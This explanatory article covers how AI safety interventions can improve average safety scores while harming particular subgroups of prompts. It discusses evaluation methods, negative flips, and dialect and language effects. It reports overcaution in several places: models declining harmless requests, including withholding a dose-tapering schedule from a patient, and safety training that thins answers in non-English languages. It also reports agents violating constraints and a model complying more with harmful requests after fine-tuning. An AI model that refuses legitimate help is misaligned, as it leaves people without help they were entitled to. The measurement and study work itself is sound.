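# Safety Interventions That Help on Average but Harm Some Inputs

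## How can an intervention help on average and still harm some inputs?

A safety intervention is a change that developers make to an AI model, or to how a product uses it, to make its behaviour safer. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn from large bodies of text to answer written requests, known as prompts. Developers usually judge an intervention by its average effect. They run a set of test prompts with and without the change and compare the number of bad responses. That number can fall even though the model has become worse on one recognisable kind of prompt, such as prompts in a particular language, because the gains on other prompts are larger than the loss.

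Most of the evidence concerns three kinds of intervention. Safety fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a scoring model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same choices without a separate scoring model. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), model providers typically apply such methods before release so that the model refuses harmful requests.

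In safety prompting, the developer adds written instructions to the model's input, such as a paragraph on which requests to decline, without changing the model's weights.

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Some directions among these numbers correspond to traits such as caution, and the developer adds one of these directions, called a steering vector, to push the model's behaviour one way. In a variant from *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), researchers raised safety-related features of the activations over the opening tokens (word fragments) of the response, each by the largest value they had observed for it. They also checked whether this disturbed the language or fluency of the output.

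Papers on safety interventions tend to summarise safety in one number. *SafeRI* (2026), which presents a method for models that handle images as well as text, reports a "safety average" over five benchmarks, or standard test sets. One model's average rose from 86.56 to 88.88. The five benchmarks include AdvBench, which tests whether a model answers harmful requests, and XSTest, which tests whether it refuses harmless ones. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also averages all its safety metrics, to reduce variation between benchmarks, but a reader looking for harm to a subgroup needs to see that variation. *GR-SAP* (2026) tests a method of preserving safety during later training and reports that the mean harmful score fell by 0.45 points on one model and 31.86 on another. These means don't show how the effect varies across prompts within each model.

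### The average effect and the subgroup effect

The notation comes from causal inference, a branch of statistics used to analyze drug trials. For a single prompt, Y(1) is the outcome with the intervention and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Y is 1 if a judge (a person or another model) scores the response as unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The effect on that prompt is Y(1) − Y(0), so a negative number is an improvement. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to changes in language models generally. The intervention might be a new prompt template or an adjustment to alignment training, and the outcome might be a safety metric.

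A developer can run the same prompt with and without an intervention, a comparison that doctors cannot make for a single patient and treatment. Because responses vary from run to run, one pair of runs is weak evidence of the intervention's effect on that prompt.

The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the change in the overall unsafe-response rate, where E is the mean over all test prompts. The subgroup effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], is the mean over only the prompts whose feature X has the value x, such as prompts whose language is Swahili. Statisticians call this the conditional average treatment effect. The feature has to be observable before the model answers. Otherwise an evaluator could define a subgroup as "the prompts with bad results" and find a harmed subgroup for nearly every intervention.

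The two quantities fit together by simple bookkeeping. Sort the prompts into subgroups that do not overlap, add up the changes within each, and divide by the number of prompts. Each subgroup then contributes its own effect multiplied by its share of the test set, P(X = x):

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = Σ P(X = x) · E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The average effect is a weighted mean of subgroup effects, so it can be negative even when some subgroup effects are positive. A positive effect is a subgroup harm, meaning that behaviour in that subgroup is worse with the intervention than without it.

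One way an intervention can help some prompts and harm others is by changing them all in the same direction when they need different things. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of conciseness, where the best degree differs between summaries and creative writing. Suppose a model's summaries are too long and its stories are too short. Training that shortens every response will improve the summaries and make the stories worse. Making a model more cautious on every prompt could have the same mixed effect if some prompts call for more caution than others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar focus on differences between users, and they warn that a model tuned to average preferences may serve some subgroups badly.

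### A worked example

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 prompts. Of these, 900 are ordinary and 100 belong to a subgroup, say prompts in one dialect.

| | Prompts | Unsafe without the intervention | Unsafe with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 180 (20%) | 90 (10%) | −10 points |
| Subgroup | 100 | 10 (10%) | 25 (25%) | +15 points |
| All | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 115 (11.5%) | −7.5 points |

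The weighted sum gives the same result as the count: 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 15 = −7.5. A developer who saw only the bottom row would correctly conclude that the intervention had removed about two fifths of the unsafe responses, but would miss that the unsafe rate in the subgroup had risen to two and a half times its original level. The subgroup also started out safer than the rest, so earlier test results would have given no reason to check it.

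The average effect depends on the subgroup's share of inputs, s. If the effect stays at +15 percentage points in the subgroup and −10 elsewhere, the average in percentage points is −10(1 − s) + 15s, or −10 + 25s.

| Subgroup's share | Overall rate without | Overall rate with | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 10.15% | −9.75 points |
| 10% | 19% | 11.5% | −7.5 points |
| 20% | 18% | 13% | −5 points |
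| 40% | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| 60% | 14% | 19% | +5 points |

The average effect changes from improvement to harm when the harmed prompts exceed 40% of the total. Below that share, the harm only makes the average improvement smaller, and a developer can't detect it because the average doesn't show that the other prompts improved by a full 10 points. Above 40%, the average shows that something is wrong, but not which prompts are harmed. It also hides the benefit to ordinary prompts, where the intervention still halves the unsafe rate.

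In general, if the intervention lowers the rate of unsafe responses by b points on most prompts and raises it by h points in the subgroup, the overall rate rises only when the subgroup's share of prompts exceeds b/(b + h). Because no rate can exceed 100%, a small enough subgroup can't raise the overall rate, however large the harm within it. If all 100 subgroup prompts drew unsafe responses after the intervention, the total would be 90 + 100 = 190, the same as before. With a subgroup smaller than a tenth of this test set, the overall rate would fall even then.

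### Smaller benefit, no effect, residual failure and harm

If an evaluator tests only the finished model and finds unsafe responses to 25% of the prompts in some subgroup, against 10% elsewhere, the gap alone doesn't show that the intervention harmed the subgroup. Even assuming, as before, that the rate on ordinary prompts fell by 10 points, the gap could have arisen in at least three ways.

| Subgroup's rate without | Subgroup's rate with | Effect | Description |
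|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | −15 points | Effect differs only in size; residual failure |
| 25% | 25% | 0 | No effect; residual failure |
| 10% | 25% | +15 points | Subgroup harm |

In the top row, the subgroup improved more than the ordinary prompts did, but it still has the highest rate of bad behaviour in the test set. This is residual failure, meaning bad behaviour that an intervention leaves in place without making it worse. Harm is an increase in bad behaviour caused by the intervention, so only a comparison with the unmodified model can distinguish the two. Withdrawing the intervention from the subgroup would return the rate to 40% in the top row but cut it to 10% in the bottom row.

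Statisticians make a related distinction between qualitative and quantitative interactions, which *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) credits to Gail and Simon (1985). In a qualitative interaction, a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, whereas in a quantitative interaction its effects have the same sign but differ in size. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives the breast-cancer drug tamoxifen as an example of a quantitative interaction, because it helps patients whether or not their tumours have oestrogen receptors, but helps those with receptors more. An intervention that improves the average while harming one subgroup must help some other subgroup, so the interaction is qualitative.

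The term "qualitative interaction" is sometimes used for more than effects with opposite signs. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* also applies it when a treatment works in one subgroup and does nothing in another. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions* (2020) uses the term for both cases but calls the first positive/negative interactions and the second absence/presence interactions. The narrower meaning is more useful for safety work because the broader one groups an intervention that does nothing for Swahili prompts with one that makes the model more dangerous in Swahili.

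Opposite signs have another advantage when the outcome is a yes or a no, because a rate that rises does so whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Differences in size can depend on the measure. If the unsafe rate falls from 20% to 10% in one subgroup and from 4% to 2% in another, the effects differ fivefold in percentage points but are the same as ratios, since both rates halve. Differences in size are usually easier to detect, as *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024) notes, but differences in sign matter more to someone trying to avoid harm. Finding unequal effects therefore isn't enough to show that a subgroup was harmed.

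### How the mix of inputs fixes the average

The weighted sum depends on the effect in each subgroup and on each subgroup's share of the prompts, which in testing is set by whoever assembled the test set. If the subgroup in the worked example made up 60% of a product's prompts, the intervention would raise the unsafe rate from 14% to 19%, even though the model would respond to each kind of prompt exactly as it did in testing.

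This problem is well known in medical statistics. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* notes that an average effect is "always relative to some population specified by investigators". *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) explains that a study's average effect differs from the average in the population doctors will treat when the characteristics that alter the effect are distributed differently in the two groups. For example, *Generalizing Conditional Average Treatment Effects From Nested Randomized Trials to Trial‐Eligible Individuals* reports that the effect of coronary bypass surgery on mortality depends on whether the patient has already had a heart attack and on how well the left ventricle works.

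The prompts in safety test sets differ greatly from ordinary queries. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared 9,089 real chatbot queries with the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. The benchmark prompts had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to one another and about 0.06 to the real queries. Kaur also argues that, regardless of these measurements, a perfect score on the test mix puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment, because the harm could come from kinds of input that the test almost never samples and users almost always send. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic. Such benchmarks may resemble real attacks much more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check.

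The best figures on how much the mix of questions affects scores come from tests of ability. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), researchers drew 1,000-question test sets from one large pool using four recipes, repeated this 100 times, and scored 15 models. A model's accuracy varied across the recipes by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean. Science questions and questions on art and sports ranked 29.5% of model pairs in opposite orders. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) extends the argument to the mix of easy and hard questions, which can also change rankings. The 2.32-point gain in the *SafeRI* average is smaller than these shifts in accuracy, but the comparison is loose because a before-and-after test uses the same prompts twice. A new mix would therefore alter the measured gain only if the intervention's effect differs between subgroups.

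Matching the test mix to the real one should bring the average closer to what users will experience, but it does not expose harm to a subgroup. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmarks publish scores weighted by deployment shares. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take de-identified conversations with an earlier model, keep the opening of each, and have the new model write the next response. If the dialect in the worked example really accounts for 10% of traffic, then 7.5 points is the correct average improvement, but speakers of that dialect still get a worse model.

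The mix of inputs can also shift in response to the intervention. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the newer model's drafts are far more often excellent, and users who receive an excellent draft then ask for something harder. On hard requests, the newer model succeeds 70% of the time and the older one 30%. In the second round, the older model receives 80 routine requests and 10 hard ones and succeeds on 83.3% of them. The newer model receives 10 routine requests and 80 hard ones and succeeds on 72.2%. Its overall success rate is 11 points lower because it receives more hard requests, even though it is at least as good on both kinds.

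A safety score could change in the same way. If a more cautious model discourages people from bringing it sensitive questions, its unsafe-response rate may fall even though no response has become safer. Replaying old conversations avoids this confusion, but it fixes the mix of prompts at what the previous model received. Li advises estimating performance separately for each class of prompts that matters.

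## How can harm to a single input or a subgroup be measured?

An evaluator can run the same prompt with and without an intervention and compare the results, as long as each run starts a fresh conversation so that neither affects the other. Doctors can't see how one patient would fare both with and without a treatment, a limit that statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference, so clinical trials compare the averages of two groups.

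The evaluator can also control for chance by running both versions from the same random seed. A language model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list of options, and a shared seed gives both versions the same draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, describe such runs as possible worlds that differ only in the model. Sharing the draws cut the number of samples they needed to compare two models' accuracy by up to 75%. They expect savings when the models are similar, such as fine-tuned versions of the same model. Evaluating safety fine-tuning requires this kind of comparison.

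Paired runs supply both outcomes only if the evaluator can score the response itself. If the outcome is what a user does next, such as following medical advice, the user reacts only to the response the product showed. The outcome for the unseen content is then missing, as Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) note in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*. Readers also can't pair the outcomes when a developer publishes two overall rates without the results for each prompt.

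### What two overall rates allow

Let p0 be the share of inputs that get a safe response without the intervention, and p1 the share that get one with it. Every input belongs in one of four cells: it gets a safe response in both conditions, only with the intervention, only without it, or in neither condition.

| | Safe with | Unsafe with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe without | a | h | p0 |
| Unsafe without | g | d | 1 − p0 |
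| Total | p1 | 1 − p1 | 1 |

The harmed share is h and the helped share is g. Since h is part of the top row and part of the "unsafe with" column, it can't exceed either total, so h ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1). For the lower limit, subtract the total of the first column from the total of the first row: p0 − p1 = h − g. Neither h nor g can be negative, so h is at least p0 − p1 and at least 0. Together:

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ h ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

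If an intervention raises the safe rate from 80% to 90%, it could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 10% of inputs. It might have fixed 10% and harmed none, or fixed 20% and harmed 10%. A larger test set would not narrow this range, because we would still not know which before and after results came from the same input.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls h the "fraction negatively affected" and proves that these bounds are as tight as the data permit. Kallus also argues that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'" For example, if half of a website's users click under the old design and half click under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked and led everyone else to click.

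Evaluators can tighten the bounds by calculating them within each subgroup and averaging the results, weighted by subgroup size. In the worked example above, the overall safe rate rose from 81% to 88.5%. Those two rates alone put the harmed share between 0 and 11.5%. But among the dialect prompts, the safe rate fell from 90% to 75%, so the intervention must have harmed at least 15% of them. Because these prompts make up a tenth of the test set, the lower bound for the whole set rises to 1.5%, while the upper bound stays at 11.5%.

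Kallus did the same with data from a French experiment on help for unemployed people. Moving everyone from private to public job counselling had a slightly positive average effect on re-employment. Without the participants' characteristics, the data were consistent with the move harming no one. When Kallus included them, the lower bound on harm rose above zero, so the move must have left some people without a job they would otherwise have found. The method can't identify those people, but Kallus suggests looking first at the groups whose average effect is negative.

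### Negative flips

An evaluator with paired results can count the inputs in cell h directly. Each is a negative flip, an input answered acceptably before a change and unacceptably after it. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defined the negative flip rate as the fraction of all inputs that are negative flips. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) applied the measure to language model updates in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*.

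Other researchers divide by only the inputs that the old version answered well, which gives h/p0 instead of h in the notation above. The rate h is the share of all inputs that got worse, and h/p0 is the risk to someone who relied on an answer that used to be good.

When the old version was often unsafe, the share of all inputs that got worse can be much smaller than the share of previously safe inputs that got worse. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, ran two generations of each model four times on the same combinations of task and agent software. Of 812 combinations, 310 showed a security compromise with Qwen3.5-27B but none with its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, while only five showed the reverse. Those five are 0.6% of all combinations but 4.4% of the 114 on which the older model had no compromise. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, seven combinations got worse, which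 is 1.0% of the total and 2.2% of those that had been safe.

A flip count leaves out changes that don't cross the line between acceptable and unacceptable, such as a harmful answer that becomes more harmful. For graded outcomes, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the old score from the new one on each input, then reports the share of inputs whose score fell and the average size of the fall.

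### Flips in real model updates

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in released model updates. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, and separately treated a sixth, the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The models are small, with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each version answered each question once under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The benchmarks test ability rather than safety, but the same counting method applies to both.

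| Benchmark | Content | Change in accuracy (points) | Previously correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7–29.3% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4–47.2% |
| GSM8K | School maths | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6–23.6% |
| MATH | Harder maths | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2–55.2% |
| HumanEval | Programming | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4–25.4% |
| MBPP | Programming | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1–14.0% |

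The ranges cover the five main updates. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and benchmark, but all 30 contained negative flips. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5, yet it got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had got right. Those 365 questions are 29.3% of the ones Qwen2.5 got right and 12.2% of all 3,000. The two accuracy rates alone would only have placed the share of all questions with negative flips between 0 and 41.5%. The GPQA figures are less informative because accuracy there was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the flips may be lucky guesses that the new version didn't repeat.

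Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that could identify likely flips as the model answers. The signals they tested included the new version's confidence in its answer, the gap between the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same text, and the distance between the two versions' internal activations. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen non-flip, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

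No signal reliably predicted which correct answers would become wrong after every update. Among questions that the old version had answered correctly, the new version's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. It scored 0.42 for the Gemma update on HumanEval, which is worse than chance, though that test had only 17 flips. Comparing the two versions' probabilities improved predictions most often on programming and harder maths, but not for every update. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the usefulness of a signal depends on the form of the answer. Confidence may capture most of the risk in a multiple-choice answer because the answer is a single decision, whereas a program can be fluent and confident throughout and still fail because of one line.

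Even the good scores depend on already knowing which questions the old version got right. Across all MMLU-Pro questions, the confidence signal's score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. This weakens any scheme that sends risky inputs back to the old model, so running and scoring both versions remains the dependable way to find flips.

### Why one response per prompt is not enough

Suppose every prompt gets a safe response 90% of the time, both with and without the intervention. An evaluator who runs each version once will see a negative flip whenever the response is safe without the intervention and unsafe with it, which happens on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of prompts. On 1,000 prompts, that is about 90 negative flips, even though the intervention had no effect. In general, if the chance of a safe response is q under both versions, the false flip rate is q(1 − q), which peaks at 25% when q is 50%.

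A model's response to the same harmful request can vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful requests, sending each request to each model 20 times with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew more than one kind of response (refusal, partial help or full help). When the temperature was fixed at 1.0 and only the seed changed, the range was 13% to 24%. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, it was still 5% to 12%, partly because the judge that classified the responses gave identical ones different labels.

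The instability was also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen's threshold counts a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. About 89% of copyright requests were unstable by this measure, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. An evaluator who compared negative flip rates by topic could therefore wrongly conclude that an intervention that had no effect had harmed copyright prompts in particular.

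False flips occur in both directions, however. In the 90% example, another 9% of prompts appear to change from unsafe to safe, so the difference between the two rates is zero, which is the correct subgroup effect. One run per prompt can therefore give an unbiased estimate of a subgroup effect, provided the subgroup has enough prompts, even though it provides little information about any single prompt.

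Shared random draws would remove the false flips between two identical versions, but when the versions differ, the number of flips depends partly on how the evaluator pairs the runs. By the bounds derived earlier, two versions that are each safe 90% of the time on a prompt can flip from safe to unsafe in anywhere from 0 to 10% of paired runs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that sharing the draws changes only the pairing, not each version's distribution of outputs. A prompt's chance of a safe response is therefore a more stable measure to compare than its number of flips.

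### Repeated runs and the Reliable Change Index

To estimate that chance, the evaluator runs each prompt several times under each version, then checks whether the difference between the two safe rates is larger than noise alone would explain. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) adapted the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli treated each test question as the patient and repeated runs as repeated measurements.

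For each version, the standard error of measurement is SEM = SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of the questions' scores and r is their reliability, estimated from how well the scores from one half of the runs match those from the other half. The two errors combine into S = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²). A question's index is its new score minus its old score, divided by S. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 counts as a reliable deterioration.

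Cacioli tested two model updates by running 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times on the versions before and after each update. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. The index classed 306 questions as reliably better, 254 as reliably worse and the other 72% as unchanged. On many of the unchanged questions, both versions were right every time or wrong every time.

The word "reliable" is too strong for some of these changes. The index applies a single error estimate to every question, and the many questions with no variation lower that estimate. In both updates, a difference of two correct answers in ten counted as reliable. But if both versions answer a question correctly 90% of the time, two sets of ten runs will differ by two or more about 24% of the time by chance. Cacioli acknowledges the single error estimate as a limitation but considers the analysis conservative, because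 separate estimates by difficulty produced even more reliable changes. For questions with middling scores, the binomial arithmetic suggests that the analysis is not conservative. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, chance alone could produce up to 299 deteriorations in the Qwen comparison, more than the 254 observed. The 270 deteriorations between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 did exceed the chance limit of 229.

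Cacioli also compared the index with single greedy runs of the Llama models. Of the 329 questions that changed between single runs, the index classed 83 as unchanged. Of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed, 179 did not change between single runs. These results suggest that comparing single runs produces both false positives and false negatives, though the shares are rough because the paper gives two inconsistent totals for changed questions in this update.

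An evaluator can instead run each prompt repeatedly with and without the intervention, and test whether the change exceeds the prompt's own run-to-run variation. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a prompt that was safe in nine runs out of ten would have to fall to three out of ten before the drop was significant at the 5% level. Smaller harms need many more runs. A four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% on one prompt requires about 200 runs with the intervention and 200 without. The same number of runs spread over 200 prompts from one subgroup would detect a fall of that size in the subgroup's average. Establishing harm to a subgroup therefore takes far fewer runs than establishing harm to each of its members.

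In Cacioli's data, academic subjects behaved like such subgroups. Llama 3.1 improved on economics, law and psychology questions but got worse at physics. Qwen 3 improved on economics, physics and psychology but got worse at law, so a law student who upgraded to it because of its higher overall score would have had a model that was worse at law.

Selecting prompts by their earlier results creates a false appearance of harm to some inputs. Of 187 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly in at least eight runs out of ten, it later did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Some of the original high scores were due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next set of runs. A flip rate that counts only previously acceptable answers has the same weakness. The evaluator can avoid this problem by using one batch of runs to select the prompts and a fresh batch to measure the change.

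### Harmful answers and harmful omissions

All of these measures depend on what the judge counts as unsafe. If the judge counts only harmful content, every refusal scores as safe, so the measures can't detect when an intervention harms users by making the model refuse to help.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored six models on 60 medical scenarios, separating commission harm (saying something dangerous, from 0 to 3) from omission harm (leaving out what the user needs, from 0 to 4). Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick had nearly the same commission scores, 0.61 and 0.60, but their omission scores were 0.86 and 2.28. A test that measured only commission harm would have rated the two models as about equally safe.

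One scenario concerns a patient with ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. In all five graded responses, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it explained the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, it gave a schedule every time. Gringras chose scenarios in which caution and helpfulness conflict, so the scores don't measure how common such omissions are in ordinary use. The study also doesn't show that safety training causes them, because it compared different models rather than one model with and without the training. The two automated judges also disagreed widely about omissions.

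Most potentially severe errors on more typical medical questions are also omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases drawn from doctors' real requests for specialist advice. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the potentially severe errors.

Adding the two kinds of harm together can hide changes in each, just as averaging across inputs can. Suppose a new instruction lowers the rate of harmful answers to medical prompts from 8% to 3% but raises the rate of harmful omissions from 10% to 15%. The total stays at 18%, which hides the trade-off. With separate scores, the evaluator can see it and check whether the same users experience both kinds of harm.

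### What to compare with

Whether an intervention harms a subgroup also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 40% of the prompts in some subgroup before any safety work. Fine-tuning lowers this to 10%, and an added instruction then raises it to 25%. The two interventions together helped the subgroup compared with the original model, but the instruction harmed it compared with fine-tuning alone. The developer would do better to remove the instruction and keep the fine-tuning. To judge one intervention, the evaluator needs to compare the model with a version that lacks only that intervention.

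Comparisons between releases can't isolate the effect of one intervention, since developers change many things at once. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate rose in four of the nine, with the largest rise, from 40.0% to 62.8%, between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. This comparison is useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade, but it can't show whether any particular piece of training caused the rise. *V³AST-Bench* gives the same caution about its own results, which are much more favourable.

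An even weaker baseline is having no model at all. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. Every system therefore beats inaction on average, even though the worst has about eight times the severe error rate of the best. A developer could replace the best system with the worst and still describe the result as safer than no advice.

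When the intervention is further training, some flips will come from the retraining itself. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found negative flips on at least 1.55% of inputs when only the random seed used in training changed. The models in that study analysed sentence structure and were much smaller than today's, so the figure may not apply to current models. To measure the equivalent for a current model, an evaluator can repeat the training without the safety data under several seeds, then check whether the safety-trained model differs from those copies more than they differ from one another.

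## Which inputs does safety fine-tuning make worse or leave unsafe?

An early example is detoxification, a group of methods for making models produce less toxic language, such as insults and slurs. These methods worked on average, but two studies from 2021 compared models with and without detoxification and found that it made them worse at handling African-American English and text about minority groups.

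### Detoxification and dialect

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The first was further training on non-toxic text. Two others, PPLM and GeDi, steered the model away from toxic wording as it generated text. The fourth generated ten continuations of each prompt and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic. Only the first method is fine-tuning, but all four relied on the same online comments, which people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic.

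The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain of each next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. In pairs of tweets with equivalent content, the original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English version as on its counterpart. Increasing GeDi's strength raised this ratio to about 400.

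Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' writing with GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but writing quality fell more on African-American English prompts. For example, crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations over GPT-2's for staying on topic only half as often on these prompts as on White-Aligned English ones.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to spurious correlations in the labelled comments, features that often occur with the toxic label but don't make a comment toxic. Many crowdworkers don't know African-American English well and mistake it for toxic language. Many genuinely toxic comments attack minority groups, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in them. A classifier trained on these labels treats the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity, and a model steered by that classifier learns to avoid both.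 This explanation fits the finding that stronger detoxification did more damage.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a larger model at DeepMind. One of their methods was to remove documents that a classifier rated as toxic and train the model from scratch on the rest. With the strictest filter, which kept 22% of the documents, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt was toxic fell from 44% to 17%.

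Filtering also raised the model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and raised it most on text about marginalised groups. The unfiltered model had nearly identical losses on text about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering widened the difference. Before filtering, loss was lower on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but filtering raised it more for Hispanic Americans than for any other ethnic group tested. As in the worked example, tests of the original model would not have predicted these effects.

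Toxicity itself fell in both dialects. With tweets as prompts, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 72% to 22% for African-American English and from 59% to 14% for White-Aligned English. The drop for African-American English was larger in percentage points but smaller proportionally. Human raters also found improvement in both dialects, though they judged far fewer continuations toxic than the classifier did.

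Detoxification therefore reduced toxicity in both dialects but also made the models handle both less well. On either outcome alone, the interaction is quantitative, meaning that the effect differs between dialects in size but not in direction. It becomes qualitative only if the loss of quality outweighs the reduction in toxicity for speakers of one dialect and not the other. Neither study tried to weigh the two outcomes against each other.

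Severe damage can also leave the loss almost unchanged. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter that accepts at least a fraction ε of a model's output can raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n. With a 1% acceptance rate and a 100-token document, the limit is 0.046. A filter that rejected nearly everything the model wrote about female actors would therefore hardly change the loss on such text. A small gap in loss between groups doesn't rule out bias, though a large gap is evidence of it.

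### Over-refusal and thinner answers

In today's chat models, the more familiar side effect of safety training is over-refusal, or declining requests that are harmless or that the user needs answered. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested whether it affects speakers of different languages equally. They made an "unaligned" copy of each of four models, which had 27 to 72 billion weights, by removing the direction in the weights that produces refusals. They then gave each original and its copy harmless prompts that sound sensitive, in English and five other languages, and had another model choose the more helpful response. They define the "safety cost" as the share of comparisons that the unaligned copy won.

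Safety training had larger side effects in most of the other languages than in English. In many of them, it also did less to reduce unsafe responses to harmful requests. In Chinese, it improved safety nearly as much as in English, but the side effects were still larger in most models. Qwen3's side effects were small in some languages only because its safety behaviour was rarely triggered there.

Much of this loss of helpfulness doesn't show up in refusal counts. On two of the three sets of prompts, the two copies refused about equally often, but judges found the safety-trained copy less helpful. Its answers tended to be less practical and less comprehensive.

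Safety training makes responses less helpful overall only if the unaligned copy wins more often than it loses, so a worse result than in English could mean a smaller benefit rather than a loss. Removing one direction from a finished model is also not the same as never having trained it for safety, so Yoon and colleagues checked whether the removal had damaged some languages more than others and repeated the comparison on models they aligned themselves.

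Further training can change a model's safety differently in different languages, as written safety instructions can, even when the training has nothing to do with safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, whereas training in English hardly changed its compliance in English. Qwen3-0.6B became less compliant in almost every language, possibly because the training had damaged the model. These results suggest that a developer testing safety training in several languages needs a comparison model with the same amount of neutral training in each language. They can't show what safety training itself does, because the study didn't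 test it.

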